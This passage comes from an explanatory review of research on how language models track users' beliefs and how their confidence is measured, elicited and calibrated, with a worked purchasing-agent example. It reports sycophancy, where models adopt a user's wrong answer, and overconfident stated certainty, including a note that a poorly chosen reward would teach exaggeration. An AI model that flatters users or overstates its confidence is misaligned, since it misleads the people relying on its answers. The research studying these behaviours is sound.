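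But "Yes" is always the right answer in this task, so a model that agreed with everything would score 100%. Nguyen and Salim moved "Yes" to different positions among the options and found the same pattern, which rules out a preference for option (A) but not for the word "Yes". The instruction might therefore work partly by making the models more agreeable. Questions with the opposite answer, such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", would test this, but Nguyen and Salim leave them for future work.

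Better evidence that models can tell belief from truth comes from a task they cannot solve by agreeing. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red" and asked them to complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". Models with about 7 billion parameters could do both, but they needed a few worked examples to report the real color reliably. By copying small parts of the activations from one run to another, the researchers found one part that held the color and another that selected whether the model reported Anna's belief or reality. If something similar happens with a user's beliefs, a model could hold the belief correctly and still select the wrong thing to report. However, the experiment covers only third-person beliefs, and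 its text stated the true color, whereas in KaBLE the belief conflicts with the model's own knowledge.

### Reducing attention to the claim

Nguyen and Salim also intervened inside the models. When a language model computes the next token, a mechanism called attention gives each earlier token a weight that controls how much it contributes. When a claim was false, all ten models gave it a larger share of attention just before wrong answers than just before right ones. In Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, for example, the share was 7.1% before wrong answers and 3.8% before right ones. The difference was statistically significant in nine of the models and remained so after correcting for the claim's length.

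To find out whether this attention causes errors, they reduced it. Attention weights come from scores $s_{ij}$, which measure how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$. For every answer token $i$ and every claim token $j$, the intervention replaces the score with

$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \alpha, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

With $\alpha = -2$, each claim token's weight falls by a factor of about 7.4 ($e^2$) relative to the other tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%. The researchers also ran a check that the instruction experiment lacks. They asked the same model "Is it true that X?", where "Yes" is wrong for a false claim. Accuracy on those questions fell only from 83% to 80%, so the model had not simply become more likely to answer "Yes".

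The result held only in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.2 3B got slightly worse, and the other eight models changed by about a point or less. Several of those eight already scored above 94% and had little room to improve, but Qwen 3.5 4B and Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B had plenty of room and still barely changed. The method blocks only the direct route from the claim to the answer, and by then information about the claim has already spread to the rest of the prompt. The attention experiment therefore shows that reading the claim contributes to the error in Llama 3.1 8B, but it doesn't establish the cause in the other models.

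### Models from 2026

Nguyen and Salim used one English benchmark and single exchanges, and they tested no closed frontier models. The 24 models in the KaBLE study date from 2025 or earlier. It is therefore uncertain how often the leading closed models of 2026 refuse to acknowledge a user's false belief, and the most similar tests measure something else.

*Frontier models still lag behind humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reruns part of FANToM, a 2023 benchmark of conversations in which people leave, miss something and come back. The strictest score requires correct answers to every question about who believes or knows what in a conversation. GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023. In the rerun, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above 60, compared with 87.5 for people. The comparison with people is approximate because the rerun used 174 of the 870 sets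 of questions and a different grading method. The errors differ from those in KaBLE. For example, Opus 4.8 credited a latecomer with knowing a story told before he arrived.

In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including the closed model Claude Haiku 5.5, on sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence can be true, but it sounds absurd because anyone who asserts something presents themselves as believing it. It stops sounding absurd if the speaker is reading "It is raining" from a worksheet and then adds the rest as a comment. Most of the models responded to this difference. With reasoning switched on, their acceptance of the sentence rose by 53 points when the speaker was reading aloud, compared with 6 points for an ordinary sentence.

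An assistant that tracks beliefs needs this distinction because a user who pastes in a supplier's email is not asserting its contents. The result may not carry over to pasted emails, though, because the Qwen models and Haiku may have recognised the puzzle as a textbook example. They mentioned G. E. Moore, the philosopher who made it famous, in more than 89% of their reasoning.

### Recording a belief and correcting it

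Besides fact-checking too eagerly, a model can make the opposite mistake, sycophancy, and adopt the user's claim as its own answer. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" to multiple-choice questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven small open models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, and "They believe" produced less agreement than "I believe". So when a user says "I believe" before a false claim, a model may adopt the claim if asked what is true, but deny that the user believes it if asked what the user believes.

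Researchers can also confuse what a person believes with what is true. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, compared 21 ways of wording a user's opinion across 14 open-weight models. The wording with the largest effect was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which lowered accuracy by 29 points when X was wrong. Seo and colleagues count X as an error, but the question is about what "we" think, so X is a fair answer and would be correct by KaBLE's standard. The wording with the next largest effect attributed the answer to an expert and lowered accuracy by 16 points, which is probably a better guide to how far wording alone can sway a model.

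An assistant often needs to know both what a person believes and what is true. Suppose Marta writes to the purchasing agent, "I believe we have 30 days to return the pallets", and the contract allows 14. The agent needs the correct figure to schedule the return, and the firm could miss the deadline if the agent stores her belief as a fact. The agent also needs to keep a record of her belief, rather than replace it with the correct figure, because she may be planning a return on day 20 and somebody should warn her.

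In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT*, Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School recommends that a system register the belief before it verifies the fact. A developer could use a separate prompt for each step. The first would tell the model to record the belief without fact-checking it, as in "On 6 March, Marta believed that the firm had 30 days to return the pallets", and to include the provenance and date that any stored claim should have. Writing the note in the third person might help, because the newer models in KaBLE did much better with "Mary believes" than with "I believe". The second prompt would give the model only the claim "The firm has 30 days to return the pallets", without Marta's name or "I believe", and tell it to check the claim against the contract.

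Nguyen and Salim point out that an instruction against fact-checking could suppress corrections that users need. Keeping the prompts apart also limits this danger. The agent should still tell Marta about the 14 days in its reply. Once she accepts the correction, the agent has to add a new dated record of what she believes, or it will keep warning her about a mistake she no longer makes.

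## Measuring whether confidence is accurate

Before an agent uses its confidence in a claim to decide whether to cancel an order or phone a supplier, somebody has to compare its earlier confidence levels with what happened.

Suppose the purchasing agent predicts whether each of ten orders will arrive on time. It gives five predictions a confidence of 0.9 and the other five 0.6. Three predictions in each group turn out to be right.

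### Calibration error and the reliability diagram

Let $c$ be the stated confidence, and let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The confidence is calibrated if

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that the agent uses. Of the answers at 0.6, 60% were right, which is a perfect match. Of the answers at 0.9, only 60% were right too, so the agent was overconfident there.

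A reliability diagram graphs this. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence and plots one point per bin, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. If calibration is perfect, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. The purchasing agent's diagram has one point on the diagonal, at (0.6, 0.6), and one well below it, at (0.9, 0.6).

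Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to a single number, the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. For $N$ answers in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where acc is the share of right answers in a bin and conf is its average confidence. For the ten answers this is ½ × |0.6 − 0.9| + ½ × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.15.

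The agent could have reached an ECE of zero without learning anything more about deliveries. Six of its ten answers were right, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.6 would have put a single point exactly on the diagonal. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that predicting the overall accuracy every time can push ECE toward zero.

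### Scores that reward the true probability

The Brier score avoids bins and takes the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - Y_i)^2$$

At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer has a squared error of 0.01 and a wrong one has 0.81. At 0.6, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36. The average for the ten answers is 0.285.

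Glenn Brier proposed the score for weather forecasts in 1950 and, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) recounts, remarked that forecasters could not "game" it. To see why, suppose an answer has a true probability $p$ of being right and the agent states $s$. The expected loss is

$$p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2 = (s-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The choice of $s$ affects only the term $(s-p)^2$, which is zero when $s = p$ and positive otherwise. Stating the true probability therefore gives the lowest expected loss, and statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. If the true probability is 0.6, the expected loss is 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.33 for stating 0.9.

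Squaring the difference is essential. With the plain difference $|s - Y|$, an agent whose answer has a 60% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.48 for stating 0.6 but only 0.40 for claiming certainty. Training on that measure would teach the agent to exaggerate its confidence. This is one reason some developers use the Brier score as a training reward instead.

The log score is also strictly proper:

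$$\mathrm{LS} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[Y_i \ln c_i + (1-Y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\big]$$

The log score differs from the Brier score mainly in giving confident mistakes a larger penalty. A wrong answer given with 0.99 confidence gets a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score, where the maximum is 1, and 4.6 under the log score, which has no maximum.

If the agent had given every answer 0.6, its Brier score would have fallen from 0.285 to 0.24. The formula in *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) explains the drop by splitting the score into a calibration term and a refinement term. If $n_k$ answers have confidence $q_k$, and a share $\bar{y}_k$ of them are right, then

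$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (q_k - \bar{y}_k)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k\, \bar{y}_k(1-\bar{y}_k)$$

For the original confidences, the calibration term is 0.045 and the refinement term is 0.24. Changing every confidence to 0.6 removes the calibration term but leaves the refinement term at 0.24. The refinement term is small only when each group is nearly all right or nearly all wrong, and both of these groups are mixed.

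### Telling right answers from wrong ones

If Marta has time to phone about only five of the ten orders, she needs to know which five answers are the most doubtful. The usual measure of this is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often you would win, with a tie counting as half a win:

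$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

Here $c^{+}$ and $c^{-}$ are the confidences of the right and the wrong answer. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 6 pairs and the lower in 6. The other 12 are ties, which count half, so AUROC is (6 + 6)/24 = 0.5, the level of chance. If the agent gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, all 24 pairs are ties and AUROC is again 0.5. The agent is now perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help Marta choose whom to phone.

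The agent's confidence would have been both calibrated and useful if the agent had given 0.8 to five of the same ten answers, four of which were right, and 0.4 to the other five, two of which were right.

| Measure | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.6 throughout | 0.8 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.285 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Log score | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

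A risk–coverage curve shows how much this ability reduces errors when the agent answers only some questions. Coverage is the share of questions the agent answers, taking its most confident answers first, and risk is the error rate among those answers. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, the risk is 40% whether the agent gives its five most confident answers or all ten. With 0.8 and 0.4, the risk is 20% at half coverage and 40% at full coverage. Researchers often report the area under the curve (AURC), which is lower for better rankings.

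Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, because AUROC depends only on how the confidences rank the answers. Dividing every confidence by ten would leave AUROC unchanged but make the numbers absurd. That matters for an agent that acts only above a fixed threshold. But poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. If only 60% of the answers given 0.9 confidence turn out to be right, a developer can relabel that group as 0.6. *Calibeating* (2022) shows that the refinement term is the lowest Brier score that any such relabelling can reach. Relabelling cannot separate right from wrong answers that have the same confidence.

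### Bins and sample size

The ten answers are also far too few to show that the agent is overconfident. Even if each of its 0.9 answers had a 90% chance of being right, three or fewer of the five would be right about 8% of the time. A perfectly calibrated agent that gave five answers at 0.9 and five at 0.6 would have an expected ECE of about 0.14 from chance alone, almost the 0.15 in the example. With a thousand answers in the same proportions, the expected ECE from chance would be about 0.014.

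The problem persists with more ordinary test sizes. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 answers and 15 bins of equal width, and the measured ECE was systematically large. They also used ECE to choose a method for repairing calibration in each of ten real image classifiers. The choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true calibration error for only three classifiers, compared with seven when they used a version of ECE that adjusts the number of bins to the data.

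The choice of bins can hide errors as well as create them. Suppose the agent had given its two groups confidences of 0.9 and 0.3, with three of five answers right in each. With two bins, the ECE is 0.3. With a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the ECE is zero. More bins reveal such errors but leave fewer answers in each. Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of answers over bins of equal width, and found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), even then the upper bound on the bias shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as many answers.

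### Harder questions and stricter graders

Calibration depends on the test as well as the model. An agent that reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated on a test where 60% of its answers are right, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rises to 30% on a test where only 30% are right. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference for GPT-4o, whose ECE was 3.5% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, and 70.5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that it mostly got wrong.

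Brier scores from different tests are hard to compare for a similar reason. *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes that always stating the overall share of right answers, $q$, as the confidence gives a score of $q(1-q)$. On a test where 95% of answers are right, this uninformative method scores 0.0475. The useful confidences of 0.8 and 0.4 scored worse, at 0.20, only because their test was harder.

AUROC also depends on the mix of questions. If the five answers at 0.8 were about domestic orders and the five at 0.4 were about overseas ones, the agent might have noticed only that overseas orders are riskier. On a test of overseas orders alone, its AUROC would fall from 0.71 to 0.5.

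How strictly answers are graded can also change which source of confidence looks better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared the confidence that five open models stated with the probabilities of their answer tokens, using four sets of questions. In one setup, which read the token probabilities after the bare question, those probabilities were mostly below the models' accuracy and the stated confidences were above it. The first grading rule was lenient and accepted an answer that contained the reference answer or was contained in it. Requiring an exact match instead lowered accuracy by about 11 points, which brought it closer to the token probabilities and further from the stated confidence. The difference in ECE between the two sources changed by 0.181 on average, although the answers and confidences stayed the same. The difference in AUROC changed by only 0.033.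 Calculating ECE differently, on samples of about 700 to 1,150 answers, changed the ECE difference by at most 0.027. Binning matters a good deal for small samples, but with a thousand answers the grading rule can matter much more.

Grading mistakes do the most damage when they are related to the confidence being tested. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that random grading mistakes make AUROC noisier, and at worst pull it toward 0.5, but do not favor any method. Mistakes that depend on answer length can favor some methods. The probability of a whole answer falls with each added token, so when that probability is used as the confidence, long answers get low confidence. A common automatic grader that counts overlapping words also marks long answers down, even when they are right. Low confidence then coincides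 with low grades, which makes the confidence look better at detecting errors than it is. When Santilli and colleagues used answer length as the confidence signal, it did well with word-overlap graders but came last when another language model did the grading.

Language models used as graders also agreed best with human graders on 450 answers, so Santilli and colleagues recommend them. They warn against using the same model both to grade answers and to produce the confidence, because its mistakes in the two tasks would then be related. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade SimpleQA although it was one of the models they tested. However, the grader could see the reference answer, and people agreed with all 200 of the verdicts they checked.

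### Errors that cancel out

Calibration is an average over all answers with the same confidence, so opposite errors can cancel. Suppose the agent gives ten answers, each with a confidence of 0.6, and gets all five about domestic orders right but only one of the five about overseas orders. Its ECE is zero because six of the ten answers are right. Yet it is underconfident by 0.4 about domestic orders and overconfident by 0.4 about overseas ones, so the 0.6 would mislead an overseas buyer who relied on it. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a model is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals but perfectly calibrated overall.

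A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires confidence to be calibrated within every group on a list, including groups that overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) explains that if medicine is on the list, about 80% of the medical answers given with 80% confidence must be right. But somebody has to think of the groups in advance, and every extra group leaves fewer answers to check each one with.

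Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for the groups automatically. For a question $x$, they estimate

$$\delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y - c \mid X = x\,]$$

which is negative where the model is overconfident and positive where it is underconfident. A single answer is too noisy to show this, so their program learns to place questions with similar errors close together and averages $Y - c$ over each neighbourhood. A program free to choose its own groups can always find some by chance, so they penalise neighbourhoods that contain too few questions. In a simulation with three hidden groups, the overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect, and the estimates still had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors. Across twelve language models and four benchmarks, some combinations had pronounced regions of over- and underconfidence, while others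 had much the same bias everywhere. An overall diagram may therefore be accurate for one model and misleading for another, and the diagram alone does not show which.

### Scoring the decision to answer

None of these measures considers what a mistake costs. Wu and colleagues built one that does, the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS). It starts from a choice between answering and abstaining, with a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1 that sets the cost of being wrong:

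$$S_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for a right answer} \\ -\dfrac{t}{1-t} & \text{for a wrong answer} \\ 0 & \text{for abstaining} \end{cases}$$

At $t = 0.5$ a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, and at $t = 0.9$ it loses nine times as many. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p - (1-p)\,t/(1-t)$, which is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$. The agent doesn't know $p$, so it answers when its stated confidence $s$ is at least $t$.

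At $t = 0.7$, a mistake loses about 2.33 points. With its original confidences, the purchasing agent gives only the five answers it holds at 0.9, gets three right and two wrong, and scores −1.67. If its confidence is 0.6 for every answer, it always abstains and scores zero. If its confidences are 0.8 and 0.4, it gives only the five answers at 0.8, gets four right and one wrong, and scores 1.67.

Different users have different thresholds, so BAS averages the payoff over all values of $t$ from 0 to 1. The agent answers only where $t \le s$, and integrating over that range gives each answer's score:

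$$U(s, Y) = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } Y = 1 \\ s + \ln(1-s) & \text{if } Y = 0 \end{cases}$$

BAS is the average of $U$ over all answers. It is 0.11 for the original confidences, 0.23 when every confidence is 0.6, and 0.29 when the confidences are 0.8 and 0.4. It is also proper, because the expected score, $s + (1-p)\ln(1-s)$, is highest at $s = p$. The best possible score is 1, and there is no lower limit. A negative score means that abstaining from every question would have been better.

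Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-3. All twelve had a BAS above zero on MedQA and below zero on SimpleQA (−0.48 to −3.86). On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral's medium-sized model were almost identical on the older measures, with ECEs of 68.1% and 68.8% and AURCs of 0.75 and 0.74. But Llama's BAS was lower, at −2.97 compared with −1.26, because it gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1.

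The size of that gap depends partly on where Wu and colleagues cap confidence. A wrong answer at a confidence of exactly 1 would make BAS infinitely negative, so they set the cap at 0.9999, where each wrong answer scores −8.2. With a cap of 0.99, a wrong answer at the cap would score −3.6, and Llama would probably look less bad. BAS ranked models much as the log score did, because today's models are rarely underconfident. Its main advantage over the log score is that a score of zero has a plain meaning.

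Recalibration shows why that meaning is useful. Wu and colleagues used a separate set of graded answers to fit a rule that converts each stated confidence into the accuracy seen around that level, without reversing the order of any two answers. Llama's ECE on SimpleQA fell from 68.1% to 1.5%, and its BAS rose from −2.97 to 0.02. The fall in ECE alone doesn't show that the recalibrated confidence, though harmless, was almost useless for choosing which answers to trust, as with the purchasing agent's 0.6 throughout. Llama answered 19.4% of the questions correctly, and attaching 0.194 to every answer would also have given a BAS of about 0.02.

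A firm that knows how much a wrong answer would cost it does not need the average over all thresholds. It can use a single $t$, as the Omniscience Index and other benchmarks with a fixed penalty for wrong answers do, or it can give high thresholds more weight. The score of zero for abstaining is harder to adapt to agents. Lin and colleagues object that risk–coverage curves ignore the harm from stopping partway through a task, when some of the work may be impossible to undo. The same objection applies to BAS. Lin and colleagues also show that calibrated confidence at each step does not guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole task.

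A firm will seldom find published figures on how well calibrated its model is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports of nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The firm can measure calibration itself if the agent stores each forecast with its confidence and later adds the outcome. Recalibration may not take many records. For GPT-oss-120B, using 50 graded answers reduced ECE on SimpleQA from 64.2% to 6.3%. However, answers about past domestic orders would be a poor basis for correcting forecasts about overseas ones.

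## Getting a confidence out of a model

A firm needs a measure of its agent's confidence before it can grade or recalibrate that confidence. A model's token probabilities are easy to read, but they apply to words rather than claims, so developers have looked for ways to turn them into confidence in a claim. Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or ask it the same question several times and compare the answers.

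### Token probabilities

Suppose a program asks the model in the purchasing agent whether order 118 will arrive by 10 March, with the options (A) Yes and (B) No. The model gives "A" a probability of 0.24, "B" 0.56, and all other tokens together 0.20. Dividing the probability of "B" by the total for the two letters gives "No" a confidence of 0.56/0.80 = 0.70. The model doesn't have to generate anything beyond the answer, but the program needs access to the probabilities, which some hosted models do not provide.

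*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that such confidences were well calibrated for Anthropic's large models of the time, which had up to 52 billion parameters. The prompt had to label the possible answers with letters, so that each answer was a single token and paraphrases did not matter. But the method only compares the listed options. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

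Most of these were base models, trained only to predict text. A version further trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers people prefer, looked badly miscalibrated. The researchers largely repaired it by changing the temperature $T$, which flattens the probabilities when it is above 1:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of $T = 2.5$, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 become 0.76 and 0.24. The same temperature improved calibration on three different tests. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) also found that post-training harmed calibration. These results come from older models, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause distortions that no temperature could correct.

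For an answer in free text, the confidence is the product of the token probabilities, which falls as the answer gets longer. Three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73, and ten give 0.35. Averaging the log-probabilities and exponentiating the result gives 0.9 in both cases. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) notes that this adjustment has had some practical success but has little theoretical justification.

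Another problem, which averaging does not fix, arises when a model reasons before it answers. The model then predicts each token of the answer from its reasoning as well as from the question, as the formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) shows. Once the model has written "so the order will be late" in its reasoning, it is almost certain to answer "late", even if it went back and forth for a page beforehand. The resulting confidence measures how well the answer fits the reasoning and does not reflect any doubt within the reasoning.

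### Asking whether the answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues' method, P(True), uses a second prompt that gives the model the question and its proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The probability the model assigns to "A" is the confidence. This probability applies to the claim rather than to its wording. The method requires one more short call to the model and access to token probabilities.

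Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed close to 50%. Adding 20 graded examples to the prompt improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Models of every size also judged smaller models' answers better than their own. One likely reason is that a model produces an answer because it gives that answer a high probability, and the same tendency then affects its judgment of whether the answer is right.

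Showing the model some alternative answers before it judged one of them improved the results on all the short-answer tasks, but helped less with computer programs and worked solutions to maths problems. In one example, the question is who the third president of the United States was. The prompt lists five sampled answers (James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and, twice, Thomas Jefferson), and the model then has to judge whether Monroe is right.

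P(True) can score better than token probabilities and still do worse than a constant guess of 0.5. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared the two methods on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a small reasoning model. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.427 for the averaged token probabilities and 0.360 or 0.370 for P(True), depending on the prompt. A constant 0.5 would have scored 0.25.

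### Asking for a number

The most convenient method is to ask the model. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which shows the model the question and its answer and asks for a score from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"). Asking adds only a few tokens and works with any model, including those whose token probabilities aren't available.

Early results were mixed. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a model to state its confidence in its arithmetic answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Tian and colleagues (2023) obtained calibrated confidence scores for short answers through prompting alone, but that Xiong and colleagues (2024) found prompting less accurate than reading the model's internal probabilities.

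The usual failure is that a model states high confidence in nearly all its answers. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the small model Gemma 3 4B gave the top confidence to 97.7% of its answers on one test, though only 57.2% were right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, close to chance. A measure of how widely the model spread its token probabilities reached 0.701 on the same test, so those probabilities contained information about correctness that was missing from its stated confidence.

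A program can get a finer-grained confidence than the number a model prints by reading the probabilities of the digits in that number, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does. If, after "0.", the model gives "9" a probability of 0.5, "8" 0.3 and "5" 0.2, it will most often print 0.9, but the average weighted by these probabilities is 0.79. Such averages take many more values than printed numbers, so fewer answers get the same confidence.

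Larger models also have this problem. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) asked 15 frontier models for a confidence on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them unknowable. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy had worse Brier scores than someone would get by guessing at random and stating the true odds.

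A badly calibrated confidence can still help an agent decide when to abstain. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) had eleven models, including GPT-5.5, list the information they needed to answer a question and rate their confidence in each item from 0 to 1. A model answered only if its average confidence reached a threshold. The questions were the 817 in TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions. At a threshold of 0.9, the models answered 87.6% of the questions, and wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%. Skipping the same number of questions at random would have lowered wrong answers only to about 11.5%, so the confidence scores helped identify questions the models would have got wrong.

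That gain took three calls per question instead of one. About 69% of the abstentions were what Şenol calls "lost value", meaning the model gave up a question it could have got right. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 hardly changed anything, with coverage falling from 94.5% to 93.7%, so very few averages can have fallen between the two thresholds. Şenol treats the threshold as a setting to tune, not as a probability.

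### Agreement among repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answer changes. Suppose the program asks ten times how many days the firm has to return the pallets. Six answers mean 14 days, including wordings such as "two weeks" and "a fortnight", three mean 30 days, and one means 21. The simplest confidence score is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, here 0.6. Researchers call this self-consistency.

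Semantic entropy also takes account of how the other answers divide. Farquhar and colleagues compute it in three steps. They sample ten answers, group those with the same meaning, and calculate the entropy over the groups. Two answers have the same meaning if each implies the other in the context of the question, and another language model judges this. The main version weights each answer by its token probabilities, and a simpler one that performs about as well only counts answers. If $n_k$ of $M$ answers fall into group $k$, then

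$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{M} \ln \frac{n_k}{M}$$

For the pallets this gives

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and 0.90 nats equal about 1.3 bits. If the four minority answers had all differed from one another, agreement would still have been 0.6, but semantic entropy would have risen to 1.23. Ten different answers would give the maximum, $\ln 10$, or about 2.30.

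Now suppose all ten answers are "30 days", perhaps because many contracts in the training text give that period. The correct period in this contract is 14 days, so all ten are wrong. The answers form one group with a share of 1, so semantic entropy is $-1 \times \ln 1 = 0$. Ten correct answers would also give 0. No method based only on agreement can distinguish these cases, however many samples it uses.

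Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover errors a model has learned from its training data. They aim to detect what they call confabulations, which are errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, one model sometimes correctly gave KRAS G12C as the target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes wrongly gave KRAS G12D.

Semantic entropy still did well on the models of its day, with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets. P(True) averaged 0.698, even with graded examples in its prompt, and entropy over exact wordings averaged 0.691. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so these figures are also dated. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues expected it to become more competitive.

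To test semantic entropy on long texts, researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and divided these into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered every question three more times. The questions kept the answers on the same point, so a change of topic could not be mistaken for disagreement. Semantic entropy over these answers identified false claims better than P(True) or simply asking whether the claim was likely to be true.

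Grouping by meaning can also go wrong. One model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in two others. The program put these in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) studies questions with several right answers, which cause a similar error. If the program asks for a carrier that delivers to Lyon, ten different answers may all be right.

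This method requires ten full answers, plus the comparisons. If the pallet answers arrive in order of group size, sorting them takes twelve comparisons, and each can require two judgements by the other model. This takes little compute for one-sentence answers but a lot for a reasoning model, which may write thousands of tokens before each answer.

### Comparisons on reasoning models

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested how far the extra samples pay off. They used three mid-sized open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on 17 sets of questions. The models gave a number from 0 to 100 with each answer. For several samples, the researchers took the most common answer and averaged the numbers attached to it. They also combined this average with agreement:

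$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{agreement}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{average stated confidence})$$

The table gives the AUROC of each method, averaged over models and question sets.

| Method | Samples | Mathematics | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities and professional subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
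| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining sample agreement with the model's stated confidence worked better with two samples than either method alone did with eight. This is partly because two samples can only agree or disagree, so many answers tie on agreement, and the stated confidence breaks those ties. The exact weights hardly mattered as long as both methods had some.

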